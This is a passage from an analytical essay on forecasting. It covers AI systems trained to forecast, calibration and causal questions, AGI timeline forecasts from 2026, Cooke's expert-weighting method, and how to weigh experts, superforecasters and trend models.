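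This reward alone made the model explore too little on hard questions, probably because finding an answer with a 10% chance of being right instead of a 5% chance raises the expected reward by less than 0.01. Chandak and colleagues therefore rewarded right answers as well, which adds another 0.05 to that gain.

The practice questions came from about 250,000 news articles. News from after a language model's training data ends can supply forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known, so the model can be trained on them without waiting for events to happen. Other models wrote 52,183 usable questions and removed hints that gave away the answers. A volunteer in the IARPA tournament who answered 65 questions a year would need about 800 years to answer that many. The small model trained on these questions matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025.

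People can't practise this way, because they can't forget last year's news. The method helps little with long-range forecasts, because practising ten-year forecasts on questions with known outcomes would require a capable model trained only on text at least ten years old.

### Calibration carried over better than discrimination

Chandak and colleagues report that their model, trained to forecast, also became better calibrated on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is encouraging, but human trainees need the skill to carry over in the other direction, from quiz practice to forecasts.

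Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured calibration and discrimination separately. They gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. The hypotheses concerned how drugs affect cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. In each of these three subjects, half the hypotheses were true.

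Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were generally too low, so their Brier scores were no better than they would have been if the models had always answered 50%. A smaller model trained on all three subjects ranked hypotheses correctly 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a model on two subjects and tested it on the third. The model's calibration carried over to the new subject but its discrimination did not, and it kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score, depending on which subject was left out.

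Bornstein and Zickafoose's students likewise seemed to carry over only a shift in confidence. The model may also have carried over a simple habit of centring its probabilities on 50%. Half the hypotheses were true in every subject, so this habit would make it look calibrated on the third subject too. On a subject where only one hypothesis in twenty was true, the habit would make its probabilities far too high. Repeating the test with unequal base rates would show whether the model had learned more than this.

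In people too, a habit of confidence could well be easier to transfer between subjects than knowledge of what matters in each. The effect is probably a different size in people, because the model had 32,000 practice cases per subject, while people get most of their improvement from the first round of feedback.

A correction made for one forecaster may also work for another. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a companion model to estimate how likely another model's answers were to be right. The companion was still useful for models trained by other methods, but less reliable for those that differed more from the original. Human forecasters differ from one another in many more ways than these models do, so a correction based on one person's record may work poorly for someone else.

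None of these studies trained a model only on quiz questions and then scored its forecasts of world events. Researchers could run that experiment fairly cheaply, with randomly chosen training material and thousands of test questions.

### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the opposition wins the next election. In about November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed to misunderstand the task. Alexander consulted experts and wrote in November 2026 that they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new test.

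Decisions usually depend on a causal question, which is even harder. Suppose the state of the economy affects both this year's election and next year's economy, but the winner has no effect on the economy.

| Economy this year | Chance | Chance the opposition wins | Chance of a bad economy next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecasts are a 49% chance of a bad economy next year if the opposition wins and 29% if it loses. The causal forecast is 40% whoever wins (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%), but a reader could easily conclude from the conditional forecasts that the opposition harms the economy.

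*PROPHET* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses the same calculation to estimate how much a reported event affects an outcome. It gets the separate probabilities from a language model and combines them by formula, because models are poor at giving the causal probability directly. The method works only if the forecaster has listed the important common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through without a machine. Human forecasters can make the same mistake about causes, but in simple cases they could avoid it with the same arithmetic.

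Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast. Alexander reports that the institute therefore plans to use *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the range of outcomes and the effect of the decision. The game is simpler than the world, so high scores wouldn't show that AI can judge real policies. But the test could show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. Forecasts of AI risk include causal questions, such as whether a ban on some AI research would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

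### Forecasts of scientific advances

Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to be enough to forecast it. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The newest model, GPT-5.4, had training data up to August 2025, and the oldest, GPT-4o, up to October 2023.

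On questions about events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 correctly identified which of four methods was behind an advance 79% of the time. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time. The other five models also did about as well as a coin toss on these date questions, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. All six models were overconfident on them.

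The age of the models can't be the whole explanation. In a Metaculus survey, nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who replied used GPT-5.4 in the spring season, when bots nearly tied with professionals. However, their bots also searched the news and averaged forecasts, and the questions were different.

The yes-or-no questions may also be a poor test of foresight. Many paired a real finding with a slightly altered version of it, so a model had to guess the exact result of an experiment. GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about, so something other than a lack of foresight must have kept its score low.

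The models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Some of this lateness came from the test's design, because every advance had happened by March 2026. A forecast made from August 2025 could therefore be at most seven months too early but any number of years too late. The surveys of AI researchers had the same problem when Alexander checked them after only a year.

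Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. People were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%. The questions were therefore answerable, but the gap may overstate people's advantage over AI, because GPT-4o was the oldest model in the study and people answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half remembered the results.

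### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters seem to err in the same direction as people when they forecast AI progress. Alexander says that both have underestimated the pace every year, including in their shared 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Wu and colleagues told models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Every model named a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. This result is weak evidence, because a model had to name April or May to avoid being late.

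The models' date forecasts were more accurate for AI than for biology, chemistry, physics or medicine, so the models may have no special difficulty predicting when AI advances will happen, at least over a year or two.

Some likely causes of underestimation are the same in AI systems as in people. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses it, so without a good search it starts from old figures. A model that copies a crowd's forecast also copies the crowd's bias. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The same habit, carried over from political forecasting, may have misled superforecasters about AI.

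To test this, a researcher could delete that one sentence from the prompt and compare the bots' forecasts on the same questions with and without it. If the bots became more accurate on AI and less accurate on politics, the rule would be a likely cause of people's errors on AI too, though only an experiment on people could confirm it. If deleting the sentence changed nothing, that would be weaker evidence about people, because a model may have learned the same habit from its training data.

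## How much weight forecasts about AI deserve

### Forecasts of general AI in 2026

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive range from "now" to the second half of the century. The table compares the main ones from 2026. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
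|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2047 |
| Metaculus community | Mid-2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
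| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
| Brockman | September 2026 | No fixed definition | Perhaps already here |

LEAP's definition is the most exact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as human labour.

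The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% lowers these to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so by their estimates AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

Panellists were also predicting each other's opinions, since the question asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. They might not agree until well after AGI arrives. This wording is easy to forget. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its first report after an error involving a question of this type.

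Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the first general AI would appear by November 2030, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 2028 to 2036. To qualify, according to Longterm Wiki, a single system has to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. In February, the median date had been April 2033. The median for "weakly general" AI was September 2027.

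Small changes in a question's wording can move the forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two events sound almost the same.

But definitions don't explain the whole spread. The AI Futures Project's target requires more ability than LEAP's, yet the project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts give theirs about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's limit on cost and its need for agreement could explain a delay of some years, but hardly the whole gap. Some of the gap may come from timing, because LEAP's survey closed six months earlier, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast.

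### Who has a stake in the answer

Company leaders raise money, hire staff and sell products based on what they expect AI to do. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in April Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. His drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, raised $2.1 billion in May.

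Brockman told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", while calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) takes this as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's claim is too vague to be proven wrong, so it deserves no weight as a forecast.

Other forecasters have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to pause or slow down, and a forecast of powerful AI in 2027 makes its case more urgent. LEAP's experts include staff of leading AI companies. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and Metaculus sells forecasting services. Public sceptics have reputations to protect.

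If a forecaster has a stake in what he predicts, that is a reason to check his record, but not to assume the opposite of what he says. Todd found that what company leaders promised within six months generally took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. If the same is true of Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, between late 2028 and late 2035. However, Todd derived his rule from much shorter predictions, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

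### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have long had to deal with experts who disagree about something nobody can yet measure. Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method he called the classical model, which weights each expert by her answers to seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should be 5% sure that the truth lies below the low figure, 50% sure that it lies below the middle one, and 95% sure that it lies below the high one. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average see one true answer below her low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above her high figure.

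Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck alone, stray at least as far from that pattern. To calculate it, the analyst works out

2N Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the share of answers that should fall in each of the four intervals (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and s is the share that did. He then looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

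An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added a score for informativeness, Σ p ln(p/r), where r is each interval's share of the plausible range. For a benchmark score between 0 and 100, an expert whose three figures are 20, 40 and 60 gets 0.56 for informativeness, and one whose figures are 35, 40 and 45 gets 1.76.

The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and rescales the products so they add up to 100%. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The table shows three invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions, before any cut-off is applied.

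| True answers in each interval | Calibration score | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.05% |

Calibration affects an expert's influence far more than informativeness does, because the calibration score can fall by a factor of thousands while informativeness changes by a factor of about three. The expert in the last row has the narrowest ranges, but they miss half the time, so she has almost no influence. Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts would have had even less, because their 90% ranges contained the truth only about 40% of the time before their course.

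In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) compared Cooke's weights with equal weights on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Cooke's weights did better on the combined score, which multiplies calibration by informativeness, but not on calibration itself. The gain must therefore have come from narrower forecasts. This fits with how equal weighting works, since averaging the forecasts of people who disagree produces a wide forecast that often contains the truth but may be too vague to use.

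### Whether the seed questions have to be about AI

Analysts often can't find good seed questions on the subject they're studying, so Hemming and colleagues also tried questions from outside the experts' field. The weights worked about equally well with either kind.

This result is only weak support for choosing AI forecasters by their record in politics. The experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different subjects, and good results on the seed questions did not reliably predict good results on new irrelevant ones. Equal performance may also mean that even the relevant questions didn't help much. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who lack relevant seed questions to use equal weights and find other ways to improve the judgments.

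The study also doesn't show that a record in politics is worthless. Cooke's method usually ranks a small panel on one or two dozen seed questions, so the ranking depends a lot on luck. Superforecasters have a much longer record, which is solid evidence of their skill at short-range political forecasting, but how much of that skill carries over to AI is a separate question.

Relevant seed questions exist for some kinds of AI forecast, such as those about benchmark scores and company revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute looks forward to identifying the LEAP panellists whose forecasts about a hard programming test were most accurate and seeing what they believe about other topics.

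That would effectively be seed weighting, which has two pitfalls. AI did better on the programming test than most panellists expected, so the most accurate panellists will mostly be those who expected the fastest progress. A single test can't show which of them understood the field better and which were just optimists. Cooke's calibration score also treats the seed answers as independent. If one new model raises ten benchmark scores at once, a forecaster can miss ten ranges because of a single mistake and lose almost all her weight.

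### Four results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much independence matters. The table gives the probabilities that AI experts and superforecasters assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
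| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four, multiplied | 0.20% | 0.0031% | 65 |
| All four, averaged | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the two groups are equally likely to have the more accurate view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, she should multiply the probabilities. The evidence would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1, making her about 98% sure of them. If all four results reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, she should count it once. The averages then favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which makes her about 71% sure.

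The right figure is probably between the two. The benchmarks all measured language models, but the Olympiad came later and tested long proofs. If the four results count as two separate surprises, the ratio is about 6.5 to 1 and she ends up 87% sure.

The calculation also favors the experts too much. On the three benchmarks, it uses the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, so the group that expected higher scores would have had the larger probability whatever the result. A fairer method compares how likely each group thought the exact score was. If both groups' forecasts were bell-shaped and equally wide, this method lowers the three benchmark ratios to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the product for all four results from 65 to 21. Keeping the original method but leaving out the Olympiad result, which counts only because AI won early, lowers the product from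 65 to 17.

None of these corrections changes which group comes out ahead, and they affect a forecast less than one might expect. Suppose the superforecasters give 10% and the experts 30% on a new benchmark question. Equal weights produce a forecast of 20%, a 71% weight on the experts produces 24%, and a 98% weight produces just under 30%.

However, no set of weights can raise the forecast above 30%. Both groups expected too little of AI in 2022, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove that shared error. The reader would have to correct it separately, for example by looking at how far last year's results exceeded everyone's expectations.

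### Following superforecasters

Superforecasters have the best-documented record of any group discussed here. Across the 2022 tournament, they did about as well as specialists answering in their own fields. They are about the best source for someone who needs forecasts on many subjects and can't find a good specialist for each.

Following their forecasts also no longer means expecting slow progress. In LEAP's spring survey, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

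They earned their record mostly on other subjects, though, and the four results above favour the experts on AI. Their newer forecasts may have fixed the problem, but so far this is only a change of opinion. It shouldn't count as a track record until more questions have resolved.

### Following AI experts

AI experts often learn of a new method months before other people do, and this seems to have helped them considerably in forecasting benchmark results in 2022. Expertise has also helped with longer-range forecasts in another field. Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists were still better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would build a bomb 25 years later.

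Advice to follow the experts is of little use when they disagree so much. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like the progress in mathematics that followed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". More than 1,000 AI researchers had predicted that a famous open problem would be solved around 2054. A reader in 2025 had little reason to trust Schmidt over a thousand researchers.

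Experts also get asked about subjects they haven't studied. Someone who trains language models doesn't necessarily know how quickly hospitals will buy them or how a parliament will react to them.

### Following trend models

A trend model uses years of measurements of a quantity to calculate how fast it grows and when it will reach a level that stands for some milestone. Modellers have to write down their assumptions, so others can rerun the model with different ones. The method also has no built-in bias toward the status quo. In the 2022 tournament, simple rules that extended current trends did at least as well as individual forecasters.

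Even people who followed the trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by year's end. She chose 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

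*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated a task length of about 12 hours for a new model. If that length kept doubling roughly every six and a half months, it would reach around 35 hours by the end of the year, inside Cotra's range but well above her middle estimate. METR's measurement had become very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long.

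A deeper problem comes at the last step, when the modeller has to decide what level of the trend counts as the milestone. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to 4. He had also decided that AI needed an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

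The table shows how much such choices change the date if growth stays exponential. It starts from the record of 1.5 hours at 80% success in April 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Task length required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 66 months | 48 months |
| One year | 57 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes bring the milestone forward by two years. The doubling time comes from data, but Kokotajlo lowered the required task length because one new model had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the choice of required length is a huge weakness of their method, because it is unclear whether any task length corresponds to an automated coder. They added that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate. The table assumes it won't.

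The choice of trend also matters. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts observed that in the group's own grading of *AI 2027*, company revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up that AI gave developers was at only 17%. One of the scenario's writers replied that revenue had since passed the prediction. By November the speed-up had apparently passed its prediction too. Lifland and colleagues estimated that, with AI's help, progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4% in even their most aggressive model.

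They responded with several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of AI that can replace a company's best researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share inputs, especially METR's report on Anthropic and Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. METR itself would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

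### Giving no group much weight

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments stop arguing over exact probabilities and use forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could plan for early AGI in the same way. Governments would also agree in advance on events that trigger a review, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

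This advice suits a field in which most methods have hardly any track record and forecasts can move by years within months. It also sometimes removes the need to choose between the groups. Even the forecast from LEAP's experts, which has the latest date in the table, implies about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. A government that would take some precaution at those odds can take it without deciding which group is right.

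Nobody can prepare fully for every scenario. A finance ministry that spends a hundred times as much on pensions as on preparing for early AGI has weighted the scenarios, even if it never wrote down a probability. Waiting for triggers before acting is also risky if change comes quickly. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and that events might then overtake much of the preparation their paper describes. They also trust some forecasts more than others, and think trends in computing power and investment contain real information about the near future.

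### Matching the weights to the question

Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are the easiest to weigh, because there are past forecasts to compare. A sensible forecaster would start from the latest trend on the log-odds scale, then adjust it towards the views of AI experts and, to a lesser extent, those of superforecasters. The 2022 results would justify giving the experts perhaps 70–90% of the combined weight given to the two groups. That share should shrink if the superforecasters' newer forecasts prove more accurate.

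Forecasts of economic effects often differ very little between groups, so the choice of group matters little. LEAP's experts expect the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, while superforecasters expect 86 and the public 83. People with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires at big technology companies in 2023 and make up about 7% now. For 2040, experts expect 7.8% and superforecasters 10%. When the differences are this small and no group is clearly more accurate, it is hard to improve on weighting the groups equally. The main danger is an error the groups share, such as their low forecasts of AI companies' revenue.

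Forecasts of the economy after AGI are much less solid. Metaculus users expect that five years after AGI, the world economy will be growing by about 7% a year and only about 40% of Americans will have jobs. Only 35 people answered the growth question, and 28 answered the jobs question.

No one has a track record of forecasting the arrival of AGI, and no seed question closely resembles it. AI systems that make forecasts don't solve this problem because, as Alexander notes, researchers don't yet know how their accuracy declines on unusual questions. The best a reader can do is avoid giving any forecast a weight of zero or 100%. If she gives the AI Futures Project a weight of a quarter, takes 50%, the middle of its range, as its chance of such powerful AI before 2028, and assumes everyone else puts that chance at zero, her own estimate should be about 12%. That gives her reason to plan for such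 AI even if she strongly doubts the project's forecast.

Accuracy can't be used to weight forecasts of catastrophe either, because the tournament found no link between people's accuracy and their estimates of the risk. It would be a mistake to apply the experts' 71% or 98% weight from the benchmark forecasts to their 3% forecast for extinction by 2100. There are no relevant seed questions, so Hemming and colleagues' advice suggests equal weights, and the average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1.7%.

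The higher estimate dominates an average like this. Giving the experts a weight of only a tenth still produces 0.64%, well above the superforecasters' 0.38%. A reader who wants to stay close to the superforecasters' figure has to be nearly certain that the experts are wrong. But the same arithmetic gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a large number. Replacing the experts' forecast with the 20% median of the worried group in the 2023 debate, at the same weight, would raise the result to 2.3%. Most of the result then depends on whom the reader counts as an expert, which a forecasting record can't settle.

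LEAP may eventually provide better evidence of how well people forecast AI's lesser dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists forecast smaller harms from AI, losses from cybercrime, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The forecasts of lesser harms will resolve whether or not a catastrophe happens, so they could serve as seed questions on AI risk. Someone who predicts cybercrime well may still know little about extinction, but their record would be more relevant than one on elections or benchmark scores.
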